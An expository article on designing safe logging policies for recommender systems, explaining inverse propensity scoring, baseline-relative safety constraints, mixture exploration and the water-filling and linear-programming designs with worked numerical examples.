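# Safe data collection: designing logging policies that explore without falling far below a production baseline

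## The problem: learning from logged data without giving up much reward

Streaming services, online shops and advertising networks use automated rules, or policies, to choose what each visitor sees. They keep trying to improve these policies because new items arrive and tastes shift. To do so, they need data about choices the current policy seldom makes, which they can only get by showing some visitors things they may like less. Safe data collection is the problem of gathering informative data while limiting the lost reward. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) formulates this as an optimisation problem in which the probabilities of a data-collecting policy are chosen to make the data as informative as possible while keeping expected reward above a set fraction of the current policy's.

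*Safe Optimal Design with Applications in Off-Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton's talk on an earlier version of the work, describes a routine with three steps. A platform first deploys a logging policy, which earns reward and records data. This is the step that safe data collection concerns. Analysts then use the log to learn a promising new policy. Finally, an A/B test compares the new policy with the incumbent on randomly divided live traffic to determine which to use.

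### One slot on a home page

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the example of a content platform whose home page has room for one prominent recommendation. When a user arrives, the platform observes a context x, meaning the user and circumstances such as the time of day. It picks an action a, the item to display, from K items, and records a reward r, which is 1 if the user streams the item and 0 otherwise. It does not observe what the same user would have done with a different item.

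A policy π gives the probability π(a | x) of each action a in each context x. The expected reward of action a in context x is r̄(x, a). The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected reward per visit, which is the sum over actions of π(a | x) r̄(x, a), averaged over the contexts that arrive. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. As Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, it assumes that contexts arrive independently of earlier actions and that an action's rewards do not drift over time. A feed with several slots, or a social network where one user's choice affects another's, would not fit this simple model.

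Suppose all users are alike and there are three items: a podcast, a playlist and an audiobook. The production policy π0, the trusted one now in use, shows them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The items' true streaming rates, which the platform does not know, are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. So V(π0) = 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.29, and the platform could raise this to 0.5 by always showing the podcast.

A production log of 1,000 visits contains about 100 showings of the podcast, enough to estimate its streaming rate with a tolerable standard error of 0.05. But real catalogues have thousands of items. If π0 showed the podcast once in a thousand visits, the log would contain about one showing, and the estimated rate would be either 0 or 1. If π0 never showed it, more logging under π0 would not help. A personalised production policy also shows the podcast mainly to people who have listened to podcasts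 before, so the average in the log mainly reflects their behaviour, while a new policy might show the podcast to everyone else.

### Reweighting the log

Estimating the value of one policy from data logged by another goes by the name of off-policy evaluation. Let πe be the logging policy and π1 the target policy, the candidate whose value the platform wants to know. The inverse propensity score (IPS) estimator averages the logged rewards after weighting each by the ratio of the target probability to the logging probability:

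V̂(π1) = (1/n) Σt [π1(at | xt) / πe(at | xt)] · rt

Suppose a target policy reverses the probabilities of the production policy π0, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the platform logged five visits under π0.

| Visit | Item shown | Logging probability | Target probability | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | audiobook | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | audiobook | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
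| 3 | playlist | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | podcast | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | audiobook | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 7.17, and dividing by five gives an estimate of 1.43. A streaming rate cannot exceed 1, and the true value of π1 is 0.39. If the fourth visitor had ignored the podcast, the estimate would have been 0.23.

The estimator is still right on average. The podcast appears in a tenth of the rows, and each of those rows counts six times, which gives the podcast the same 0.6 share it has under π1. The expected contribution of one row is Σa πe(a) · [π1(a)/πe(a)] · r̄(a). The logging probabilities cancel, leaving Σa π1(a) r̄(a), which is V(π1). This requires πe(a) > 0 wherever π1(a) > 0. If the platform never logs the podcast, its term (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30) drops out, and the estimate settles at 0.09 however long the log grows.

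The price of this unbiasedness is variance. For rewards of 0 or 1, Douglas and colleagues' expression for the variance reduces, with a single context, to

(1/n) [ Σa π1(a)² r̄(a) / πe(a) − V(π1)² ].

In the example, the podcast contributes 0.36 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.8 to the sum, and the other two items together contribute less than 0.07. Over 1,000 visits, the standard error is 0.041. If the podcast's logging probability falls to 0.01, its term rises to 18 and the standard error rises to about 0.13, a third of the value being estimated. Logging all three items equally often would reduce the standard error to 0.021.

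Even uniform logging can leave too little usable data when there are many actions. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) describe a push-notification system at the online marketplace Thumbtack that chose among five messages almost uniformly at random. A target policy that always picks one message for a given user matches the logged choice in only about one row in five. The other rows get weight zero, and the resulting noise is much larger than any improvement the firm could plausibly expect. They add that a carelessly computed confidence interval can make every candidate look like a significant improvement when none is.

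The main alternative to reweighting is the direct method, which fits a model of expected reward to the log and averages the model's predictions over the actions that π1 would choose. This avoids the variance that comes from dividing by small probabilities, but errors in the model bias the estimate. In Dudík and colleagues' tests on public classification data, this bias was large because a linear model fitted the outcomes poorly.

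### Why hold the logging policy fixed?

The problem as described so far doesn't require constant logging probabilities. Adaptive algorithms, which move traffic towards whatever has done well so far, can lose less reward while collecting data. However, Zhu and Kveton give practical reasons for deploying a static policy for a set period.

One reason is infrastructure, since a fully adaptive system has to collect responses and reallocate traffic in near real time. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, identify the bottleneck as updating the model, which can involve retraining, joining logs, privacy checks and human validation. Choosing an action from a finished model takes much less work. This justifies making few updates, but not quite making none, because their algorithms attain near-optimal guarantees on total lost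 reward with a number of updates that grows only as log log T over T decisions.

The other reason is that adaptive collection usually biases the plain average of an action's logged rewards. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Two items are each shown once, and the third showing goes to whichever did better, with ties going to item 1. If item 1 fails at first while item 2 succeeds, item 1 isn't shown again and its average stays at zero. If item 1 succeeds at first, it gets a second showing, which tends to bring its average back down. With true rates μ1 and μ2, the bias for item 1 is −½ μ1(1 − μ1)μ2, so if both items have a true rate of 0.5, item 1's estimated rate is 0.4375 on average.

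Adaptive logs can overstate performance as well as understate it. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that stopping an experiment when results look good, or picking out the best-looking action afterwards, biases the average upwards. For example, if a platform tests an item with a true success rate of 0.5 until its first success, the expected average is 0.69. Real experiments combine these practices with adaptive sampling, so the net bias can be in either direction.

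A platform can use IPS to remove the bias if it records the probability of each action at each step. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019), Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues simulated a trial that split traffic evenly between two identical arms for the first half, then sent 90% to whichever arm was ahead. The plain average was too low. The IPS estimate was centred correctly but did not follow a normal distribution, so the usual confidence intervals no longer applied. They reweight the observations to restore normality. *Demystifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) reviews this and other remedies and concludes that the problem is not yet solved, partly because reweighting can waste data and may fail when the stopping time is adaptive.

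So bias is probably the weaker part of the statistical case, at least for a platform that keeps good logs. Having too little data on actions that started badly is harder to fix, because no estimator can replace observations that were never collected. With a fixed πe, every action keeps its share of traffic and the standard formulas hold.

### The safety constraint

The logging policy serves real users, so the platform needs a limit on what it may cost. Let R be the set of reward vectors r̄ that the platform considers possible. Zhu and Kveton require

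V(πe; r̄) ≥ α V(π0; r̄) for every r̄ in R,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the safety level. A platform with no prior information takes R to be all vectors with entries between 0 and 1. Past experiments may justify a smaller set.

The words "for every" make this requirement strict, because the platform does not know the true rates. Under the true rates in the example, uniform logging has value 0.33 and the production policy 0.29, so a platform that knew those rates could explore uniformly without losing reward. But the requirement must also hold if users always stream the audiobook and nothing else. In that case the production policy would earn 0.6, so α = 0.8 would require at least 0.48, and uniform logging would still earn only 0.33.

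Zhu and Kveton also mention an additive version, V(πe; r̄) ≥ V(π0; r̄) − c, where c is a fixed permitted loss per decision. The choice matters when rewards are small. If the baseline earns 0.02 per visit, α = 0.8 allows a loss of 0.004, whereas c = 0.05 allows the platform to lose all of it. The multiplicative form only makes sense when rewards cannot be negative. If the baseline value were negative, a fraction of it would be higher than the baseline itself, so the constraint would require the new policy to improve on the baseline.

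Both versions constrain an average, which can hide large losses for some users. Suppose the streaming rate falls from 0.30 to 0.05 for a tenth of users during logging and stays the same for the rest. The overall value falls only to 0.275, which is still above the 0.24 that α = 0.8 requires. Without information about rewards, the constraint rules this out if the affected users form their own context. The worst case sets rewards in all other contexts to zero, so the bound must hold in each context separately. Once the platform uses knowledge about rewards, gains in one context can offset losses in another.

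Even when a new policy maintains the average reward within a context, it can make some individuals worse off. *What's the Harm?* (2022) studies the fraction negatively affected, the share of people for whom a change of policy makes the outcome worse. Suppose half of all users would stream the playlist and half would stream the audiobook. Replacing one with the other does not change the average. Nobody loses if the same users like both, but if they are different users, half of all users lose the item they would have streamed. These cases look the same in the log because each user saw only one item. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives the example of an education policy that raises average test scores but disadvantages some subgroups.

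Finally, the constraint covers only the reward that the platform measures. Firms often log a quick signal, such as clicks, because the outcome they care about, such as a purchase, takes weeks to arrive. Lee and colleagues built a synthetic case in which the quick signal correlated strongly with the real outcome across users (a rank correlation of 0.77), yet the policy that maximised the signal did half as well on the real outcome as choosing at random. They designed the case to produce this effect, so it isn't evidence of how often the effect occurs, but it does show that a constraint that keeps clicks above a minimum may not do the same for purchases.

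### Measuring how informative a logging policy is

It remains to put a number on the quality of the data. Assume the K actions are unrelated, so that showing the podcast teaches nothing about the playlist. Over n visits with a single context, a logging policy π shows action a about nπ(a) times. If individual rewards have variance σ², the average of the rewards logged for a has variance of about σ²/(nπ(a)). The least certain estimate belongs to the action with the smallest probability, and its variance is σ²/n times

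g(π) = maxa 1/π(a).

The design width, g, is the variance factor. With several contexts, the maximum is taken over contexts as well as actions. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the standard deviation, and so to the square root of g, although Zhu and Kveton loosely call it proportional to g itself. Minimising g or its square root leads to the same policy.

In the example, g(π0) = 1/0.1 = 10, while uniform logging has g = 3, the lowest value possible with three actions. Rewards between 0 and 1 have variance of at most ¼, so over 1,000 visits the standard error for any item is at most 0.050 under π0 and 0.027 under uniform logging. π0 therefore needs 3.3 times as many visits as uniform logging to guarantee the same precision for its least-shown item. No IPS weight can exceed g either, because target probabilities are at most 1.

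Because g depends on the worst action, it suits a platform that does not yet know which policies it will evaluate, but it can be a poor guide for one that does. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a target policy that showed only the ten best. A log of 1,000 visits, spread over the ten items with the highest estimated rewards, gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 visits of uniform logging. Most of the uniform log covered items that the target policy would never show.

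For a platform without such a target in view, the design problem is now complete:

minimise g(πe)

subject to πe being a probability distribution over the K actions, and V(πe; r̄) ≥ α V(π0; r̄) for every r̄ in R.

At α = 0, the constraint doesn't restrict πe, and the solution is uniform logging, with g = 3 in the example. At α = 1, if the platform knows nothing about rewards, πe cannot give any item less probability than π0 does. Since both policies' probabilities sum to 1, πe must equal π0, and g = 10. For values of α in between, the best attainable g lies between 3 and 10. The usual industry recipe, which follows π0 most of the time and otherwise chooses uniformly at random, satisfies the constraint but may not reach the best g.

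## Mixing in uniform exploration, and the water-filling design that improves on it

In 2009, Yahoo! showed randomly chosen news articles to some visitors to its front page so that it could use their clicks to evaluate new recommendation algorithms. The page's main panel highlighted one article at a time from a pool of about 20, which human editors refreshed every hour. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, call the visitors who saw random articles the "random bucket". This group supplied about 40 million records between 1 and 10 November.

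Because every article had the same chance of appearing, Li and colleagues could evaluate a new policy without weights. They kept only the logged visits where the new policy would have picked the article the visitor saw. With 20 articles, this keeps about one visit in 20, or roughly 2 million of the 40 million. The click rate on those visits estimates the new policy's click rate. They tested the method on a policy then running live, which showed the article with the highest estimated click rate. The estimate came very close to the live click rate on each day.

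In November, Yahoo! used cookies to assign visitors to the random bucket, so a visitor in the bucket saw random articles on every visit. In an earlier experiment in May, which *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes, the site made a new random assignment at each page view, so a visitor could leave the bucket by refreshing the page.

Either way, the site's traffic as a whole follows a mixture of two policies. If a share α of visits goes to the production policy π0 and the rest see one of K actions uniformly at random, action a appears with probability

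α π0(a) + (1 − α)/K.

Zhu and Kveton describe mixing in uniform exploration as common industry practice. For example, a firm whose logging policy must earn at least 95% of the production policy's reward sends 95% of its traffic to the production policy and spreads the other 5% evenly over all the actions.

*OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the photos in Airbnb's listings have never appeared as a cover, so the firm has no click data for them. Airbnb therefore collects randomised data by testing eligible photos on real guest traffic and logging how guests respond. Photos are eligible only if they pass checks on their quality and on whether they represent the property fairly. These checks remove some bad options before any guest sees them, which changing the mixing probability cannot do. They also reduce K, so each remaining photo gets a larger share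 of the random traffic.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, permanently runs a small stream of random traffic. Each time the system builds a feed, it has a small fixed probability of inserting one video drawn uniformly from the whole pool, according to *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The platform had earlier done something similar for two weeks to produce a public dataset called KuaiRand. *When Category Means Move* (2026) counts 893,793 random insertions in one version of that dataset, drawn from 7,583 videos, or about 118 per video. Analysts can treat the inserted videos as a uniform sample, but they cannot work out how likely a video was to appear overall because Kuaishou has not disclosed the insertion probability for KuaiRand.

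*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes that uniform exploration is intuitive and easy to implement, and that constant logging probabilities simplify both the modelling and the engineering. The paper nevertheless argues against uniform logging in its own setting, where an action is a set of continuous weights. Li and colleagues also doubted that uniform logging was feasible in every application, since it may reduce user satisfaction. Mixing in only a share of uniform exploration limits that harm, but according to Zhu and Kveton, firms rarely ask whether they use the random share well.

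### A minimum probability for every action

Suppose the platform knows only that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. A logging policy πe then satisfies the safety constraint exactly when

πe(a) ≥ α π0(a) for every action a.

To see why safety requires this, suppose that an action a always earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. Then V(πe) = πe(a) and V(π0) = π0(a), so the constraint V(πe) ≥ α V(π0) becomes πe(a) ≥ α π0(a). The platform cannot rule out these rewards for any choice of a, so the inequality must hold for every action.

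The inequalities are also sufficient. Multiplying each one by the action's expected reward r̄(a), which is never negative, and summing over actions gives V(πe) ≥ α V(π0), whatever the rewards are. The constraint over infinitely many reward vectors therefore reduces to K inequalities, each a lower bound on one action's probability. With several contexts, the same bounds apply within each context.

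In the three-item example, the production policy shows the podcast, playlist and audiobook with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At α = 0.8, their floors are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. The floors add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the platform to assign as it likes. In general, the floors add up to α and leave 1 − α. Every safe logging policy therefore has the form

πe(a) = α π0(a) + (1 − α) q(a),

where q is some probability distribution over the actions. The platform can follow π0 with probability α and otherwise draw an item from q, so the only thing left to design is q. The plain mixture makes q uniform.

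The floors also show how much reward a policy guarantees. In the worst case, a policy earns a fraction of the baseline's reward equal to the smallest ratio πe(a)/π0(a). For uniform logging in the example, the smallest ratio is 0.333/0.6, or 56%, well below the 80% that α = 0.8 requires.

The same calculation shows how Yahoo!'s two methods of assignment differ. Under the cookie method, visitors in the random bucket always saw articles chosen uniformly at random. If the production policy always shows one article out of 20, those visitors are guaranteed only 5% of the baseline, even if the site as a whole is well above its safety level. Assigning each page view separately spreads the same total loss over all visitors.

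These floors are pessimistic because they protect against cases in which users want only one item. A platform that knows something about its rewards may be able to go below them.

### Two ways a mixture wastes exploration

At α = 0.8, the plain mixture shows the three items with probabilities 0.147, 0.307 and 0.547. Its variance factor g is 6.82, compared with 10 for the production policy.

This assumes that analysts use the whole log. If they use only the random visits, as Li and colleagues did, each item has a usable probability of 0.2/3 = 0.067 and g rises to 15. On this measure, the random visits alone are less informative than running the production policy on all the traffic. Analysts may still prefer them if nobody recorded the production policy's probabilities.

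Even with the whole log, a third of the exploration goes to the audiobook, which the production policy already shows in 48% of all visits. The audiobook ends up well above its floor. The mixture also guarantees 91% of the baseline's reward, although the platform required only 80%, so some of the permitted loss goes unused.

It can use this allowance by putting less weight on the production policy. Let β be the new weight, so that action a has probability β π0(a) + (1 − β)/K. Dividing by π0(a) gives the ratio that must stay at or above α:

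β + (1 − β)/(K π0(a)).

This ratio is smallest for the action that π0 chooses most often, so that action reaches its floor first as β falls. Write p for its production probability. Setting the ratio equal to α and solving for β gives the smallest safe weight:

β* = max{ (αKp − 1)/(Kp − 1), 0 }.

If all the production probabilities are equal, Kp = 1 and the formula is undefined, but the mixture is then uniform whatever the weight. In the example, Kp = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so β* = (1.44 − 1)/0.8 = 0.55. The tuned mixture has probabilities 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48, which puts the audiobook exactly at its floor, and its g is 4.88.

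How much tuning helps depends on the most popular action. The weight on uniform exploration grows from 1 − α to

1 − β* = (1 − α) · Kp/(Kp − 1),

as long as β* is above zero. In the example, this is an increase from 0.20 to 0.45. But in a catalogue of 1,000 items where one item takes a tenth of the traffic, Kp is 100, and the weight increases only from 0.200 to 0.202.

The tuned mixture also wastes exploration on the playlist. It shows the playlist in 31.5% of visits and the podcast in only 20.5%. Since g depends on the least likely item, the playlist's extra visits don't reduce it. The playlist's floor is 0.24, so the platform could safely give some of those visits to the podcast.

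### Water-filling

Zhu and Kveton's solution is to spend the free probability on whichever actions have the least. They call it water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven bottom, where the lowest parts fill first. The steps are:

1. Multiply every production probability by α to get the floors, and sort them from smallest to largest as f1, f2, …, fK.
2. Raise the smallest probability until it equals the second smallest. Then raise those two together until they equal the third, and so on.
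3. Stop when the probabilities add up to 1.

The platform can calculate the end point directly. It finds the largest k for which k·fk + fk+1 + … + fK is at most 1. This expression is the total probability needed to raise the first k actions to the level of the k-th floor while keeping all the others at their own floors. The first k actions then share a common level,

λ = (1 − fk+1 − … − fK)/k,

and the remaining actions stay at their floors.

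In the example, the totals for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.80, 0.96 and 1.44, so k = 2, and the podcast and playlist share the level (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. Raising the podcast from 0.08 to the playlist's 0.24 uses 0.16 of the free probability, and the remaining 0.04 raises both by 0.02 to 0.26. The final policy is (0.26, 0.26, 0.48), with g = 3.85.

The table compares the designs. Its last column gives the number of visits that guarantees a standard error of at most 0.03 for every item's streaming rate.

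| Policy | Podcast | Playlist | Audiobook | g | Guaranteed share of baseline reward | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 10.00 | 100% | 2,778 |
| Plain mixture | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 | 6.82 | 91% | 1,894 |
| Tuned mixture | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.480 | 4.88 | 80% | 1,355 |
| Water-filling | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.480 | 3.85 | 80% | 1,068 |
| Uniform (unsafe) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 56% | 833 |

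No safe policy can have a smaller g than water-filling. If one did, its smallest probability would be greater than λ, so each of the first k actions would have a probability greater than λ. Each of the others would need at least its floor for the policy to be safe. The probabilities would then sum to more than kλ + fk+1 + … + fK, which equals 1 by the definition of λ, but probabilities must sum to exactly 1.

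The same count shows that the solution is unique. A safe policy whose smallest probability is λ must give at least λ to each of the first k actions and at least the floor to each of the others. These minimums add up to 1, so no action can get more than its minimum.

A platform that already runs a plain mixture can switch to either design by changing only q, the distribution it draws from when it explores. Under water-filling, q gives the podcast (0.26 − 0.08)/0.2 = 90% of the exploratory visits, the playlist 10% and the audiobook none. Under the tuned mixture, the podcast gets 62.5%, the playlist 37.5% and the audiobook none.

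Implementing water-filling in this way also preserves the safety guarantee when the platform misestimates the production policy's probabilities. The platform needs these probabilities in each context to calculate q, and some systems may only be able to estimate them. Wrong estimates make q less informative than it could be, but the logging policy still follows the actual production policy with probability α. Analysts do need accurate probabilities later to weight the whole log correctly.

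Minimising g also minimises the worst-case error of an IPS estimate. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform logging minimises this error when there is no safety constraint and the platform knows neither the rewards nor the target policy. With a single context, the worst case is a target policy that always picks the logging policy's least likely action and always receives a reward of 1. If that action has logging probability m, each logged visit contributes 1/m with probability m and zero otherwise. The variance of the estimate over n visits is therefore (1/m − 1)/n, or (g − 1)/n. Among policies that satisfy the floors, the water-filling policy has the smallest g.

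Some platforms may prefer the additive form of the constraint, which allows a loss of up to a fixed amount c per decision. Zhu and Kveton say that their results extend easily to this form, although it leads to a different policy. In the worst case, every action that the logging policy shows less often than π0 does now has a reward of 1, and every other action has a reward of 0. The loss is the total probability removed from the actions shown less often, which must be at most c. So the platform moves a total probability of c from the more likely actions to the least likely ones. With c = 0.2, the example becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with g = 3.33. This cuts the audiobook's probability by a third, which the multiplicative constraint would forbid at α = 0.8.

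### When the tuned mixture is already optimal

Water-filling does not improve on the tuned mixture when α is at most 1/(Kp). Uniform logging is then safe, because even the most popular action has a floor of no more than 1/K. Both methods choose uniform logging, which has the smallest possible g. In the example, this happens when α is 0.556 or less.

The tuned mixture and the water-filling design also give the same policy when the production probabilities take only two distinct values. The tuned mixture puts the more likely actions at their floors and divides the rest of the probability equally among the others. Raising the smallest probability further would mean taking some from an action already at its floor.

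When the production probabilities take three or more distinct values and α is between 1/(Kp) and 1, the tuned mixture is never optimal. Some action then has a production probability that is neither the smallest nor the largest. Under the tuned mixture, only the most likely actions are at their floors, so this middle action is above its own. It is also still more likely than the least likely actions, because mixing preserves the order. The platform can therefore move a small amount of probability from the middle action and divide it among the least likely ones. If the amount is small enough, every action stays at or above its floor and the smallest probability rises, so g falls. In the example, moving 0.055 from the playlist to the podcast turns the tuned mixture into the water-filling policy.

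Zhu and Kveton state the same conditions in their appendix, where they prove the last part by constructing an example. Partway through their proof, β changes meaning from the weight on the production policy to the weight on uniform exploration. Their statement also needs an exception for α = 1, where the production policy is the only safe choice and every method returns it.

This is how g varies with the safety level in the three-item example:

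| Safety level α | Plain mixture | Tuned mixture | Water-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.95 | 8.96 | 7.92 | 6.90 |
| 0.90 | 8.11 | 6.56 | 5.26 |
| 0.80 | 6.82 | 4.88 | 3.85 |
| 0.50 | 4.62 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Under water-filling, the first few points of permitted loss are the most useful. As α falls to 0.83, all the free probability goes to the podcast, and its share of visits rises by 0.9 of a point for each percentage point off α. Below 0.83, the podcast and the playlist have equal shares, and each rises by 0.3 of a point for each further percentage point. Lowering α below 0.556 has no further benefit.

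### How much there is to gain

Water-filling can reduce the plain mixture's g by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). The plain mixture gives every action at least (1 − α)/K, so its g is at most K/(1 − α). No policy can have a g below K, because the smallest of K probabilities is at most 1/K. The ratio of these two bounds is 1/(1 − α), which limits the reduction to at most fivefold at α = 0.8 and twentyfold at α = 0.95.

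A catalogue with one new item can reach this limit. Suppose there are 100 items, and π0 shows 99 of them equally often but never shows the new one. At α = 0.95, the plain mixture shows the new item with probability 0.05/100, so g is 2,000. Water-filling shows every item with probability 1/100, so g is 100. In 10,000 visits, the plain mixture would show the new item about five times and water-filling about 100 times.

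The plain mixture does badly here because it follows the production policy far more closely than safety requires. Uniform logging reduces each established item's probability only from 1/99 to 1/100, so it guarantees 99% of the baseline's reward. The tuned mixture therefore puts zero weight on π0, and its g is also 100.

But the tuned mixture loses almost all of that advantage if a single item is popular. Suppose the new item still has probability zero, one hit takes 10% of the traffic, and the other 98 items share the remaining 90% equally. The hit soon reaches its floor, so the platform can add little more uniform exploration. The tuned mixture's g is 1,800, only slightly better than the plain mixture's 2,000. Water-filling leaves the hit at its floor of 0.095 and divides the rest equally among the other 99 items, which gives a g of 109. Tuning the weight is therefore a poor substitute for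 water-filling on a platform with both popular and new items.

Water-filling improves on the plain mixture partly by taking more risk, because at the same α it uses the whole permitted loss and the plain mixture does not. There may also be good reasons why the production policy rarely shows certain items. Suppose the true streaming rates are 0.1 for the podcast, 0.2 for the playlist and 0.5 for the audiobook. Then π0 already favours the best item and earns 0.37 per visit. At α = 0.8, the plain mixture earns 0.349, a loss of about 6%, while water-filling earns 0.318, a loss of about 14%.

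A fairer comparison might hold the actual loss equal. With these streaming rates, a mixture that puts a weight of 0.50 on π0 also earns 0.318. Its g is 4.60, so water-filling still gives better data for the same loss, and the mixture would also break the safety constraint. But if the rates were 0, 1 and 0.5, water-filling and uniform logging would both earn 0.5 per visit, and uniform logging has the smaller g. Water-filling is optimal for a platform that has to guard against every possible set of rewards, but it may not be the way to explore that loses the least under the actual rewards.

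The improvement is also small when there are many actions and the production policy is deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in a given context. The plain mixture gives each of the other K − 1 actions a probability of (1 − α)/K. Unless α is low enough for uniform logging to be safe, the best safe policy divides 1 − α equally among those actions, which reduces g from K/(1 − α) to (K − 1)/(1 − α). With 100 actions and α = 0.95, g falls from 2,000 to 1,980. The tuned mixture achieves the same result, because a deterministic policy has only two distinct probabilities.

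The value of water-filling therefore depends partly on how often production policies are already random. Douglas and colleagues say that firms rarely use deterministic policies, because recommendation systems usually aim for variety. Zhu and Kveton say that capacity limits or fairness requirements may prevent a platform from always choosing the same action. But Yahoo!'s live policy showed a single winning article until the next update, and an Airbnb host picks a single cover photo. Water-filling would improve little on a plain mixture in either case.

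A platform's overall traffic can be misleading here. Suppose the production policy uses listening history to show 10% of users only the podcast, 30% only the playlist and 60% only the audiobook. The total traffic matches the example, but the policy is deterministic for each group, and the floors apply to each group separately. At α = 0.8, water-filling can give each group's other two items a probability of only 0.1 each, so g is 10 instead of 3.85. With the plain mixture, g would be 15.

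## Using known reward ranges to explore more

Water-filling keeps the audiobook at 0.48 in case users want nothing but audiobooks. But after a platform has run for months, its operators usually know something about its rewards. If the logs contain thousands of podcast streams, they can rule out a streaming rate of zero for podcasts.

Zhu and Kveton call such knowledge side information and express it as a lower bound L(a) and an upper bound U(a) on each action's expected reward r̄(a). The safety constraint has to hold only for rewards within these bounds. The logging policy can then choose an action with probability below its floor, α π0(a), as long as the other actions are sure to make up the lost reward.

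Suppose the platform knows that the podcast and the playlist each earn at least 0.2 per showing and that the audiobook earns at most 0.9. The water-filling policy, (0.26, 0.26, 0.48), gives the podcast and the playlist a combined probability 0.2 above their floors, which earns at least 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per visit. The platform can give up this much reward to explore more. Moving a probability s from the audiobook to the other two items loses at most 0.9s and gains at least 0.2s, so the net loss is at most 0.7s. Setting 0.7s = 0.04 gives s = 0.057. The audiobook falls to 0.423, the other two rise to 0.289 each, and g falls from 3.85 to 3.47.

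### From infinitely many constraints to one linear program

To solve the problem in general, write d(a) = πe(a) − α π0(a) for the amount by which an action exceeds its floor. The design is safe if

Σa d(a) r̄(a) ≥ 0 for every r̄ with L(a) ≤ r̄(a) ≤ U(a).

The intervals don't depend on each other, so we can find the worst case for each action separately. The worst case is the lowest possible reward, L(a), for an action above its floor, and the highest, U(a), for an action below its floor, because the baseline would have shown that action more often. In the example, the surplus on the podcast and the playlist adds at least 0.257 × 0.2 = 0.051, and the shortfall on the audiobook removes at most 0.057 × 0.9 = 0.051.

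The difficulty is that the platform doesn't know which actions will end up below their floors until it has chosen πe. It could try every combination of lower and upper bounds, but there are 2^K of them. That is eight for three items and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Zhu and Kveton avoid this by adding a variable z(a) for each action and solving

maximise γ

subject to πe(a) ≥ γ for every a, and Σa πe(a) = 1,

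z(a) ≤ d(a) L(a) and z(a) ≤ d(a) U(a) for every a,

Σa z(a) ≥ 0.

γ is the smallest logging probability, so maximising it minimises g. The two limits on z(a) keep it at or below the action's worst-case contribution, whether that comes from the lower or upper end of the interval. If the z(a) can still sum to at least zero, the worst case is safe. The program is linear because L, U, α and π0 are fixed. It has 2K + 1 unknowns and 3K + 2 constraints, so a catalogue of 1,000 items has about 2,000 unknowns, which an ordinary solver can handle.

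Zhu and Kveton's main derivation reaches the same answer through linear-programming duality. For a fixed πe, finding the worst rewards is itself a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions bound those of the original. The dual here writes each d(a) as z1(a) − z2(a), where neither part is negative. For any such split and any rewards inside the intervals,

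Σa d(a) r̄(a) = Σa z1(a) r̄(a) − Σa z2(a) r̄(a) ≥ Σa [L(a) z1(a) − U(a) z2(a)].

If the right-hand side is at least zero for a single split, πe is therefore safe for every reward vector in the intervals. By strong duality, the best split makes the two sides equal in the worst case, so the method doesn't reject any safe design. Instead of checking infinitely many reward vectors, the platform only has to find one split, and it can search for the split and πe in the same linear program. In the example, z1 = (0.209, 0.049, 0) contains the surpluses and z2 = (0, 0, 0.057) contains the shortfall.

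### Which bounds help

Uniform logging would be safe if the podcast and the playlist each had a lower bound of 0.4 and the audiobook had an upper bound of 0.7. It would put the podcast and the playlist above their floors of 0.08 and 0.24 by a total of 0.253 + 0.093 = 0.347, and the audiobook below its floor of 0.48 by 0.147. The surplus would add at least 0.347 × 0.4 = 0.139 to the reward, and the shortfall would reduce it by at most 0.147 × 0.7 = 0.103. The design would therefore reach the minimum, g = 3.

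The table shows what each piece of knowledge adds. The last column gives the share of the baseline's reward that the design would still guarantee if the bounds were worthless.

| What the platform knows | Podcast and playlist, each | Audiobook | g | Guarantee without the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.260 | 0.480 | 3.85 | 80% |
| Audiobook at most 0.9 | 0.260 | 0.480 | 3.85 | 80% |
| Podcast and playlist at least 0.2 | 0.285 | 0.430 | 3.51 | 72% |
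| Both of these | 0.289 | 0.423 | 3.47 | 70% |
| Podcast and playlist at least 0.4, audiobook at most 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 56% |

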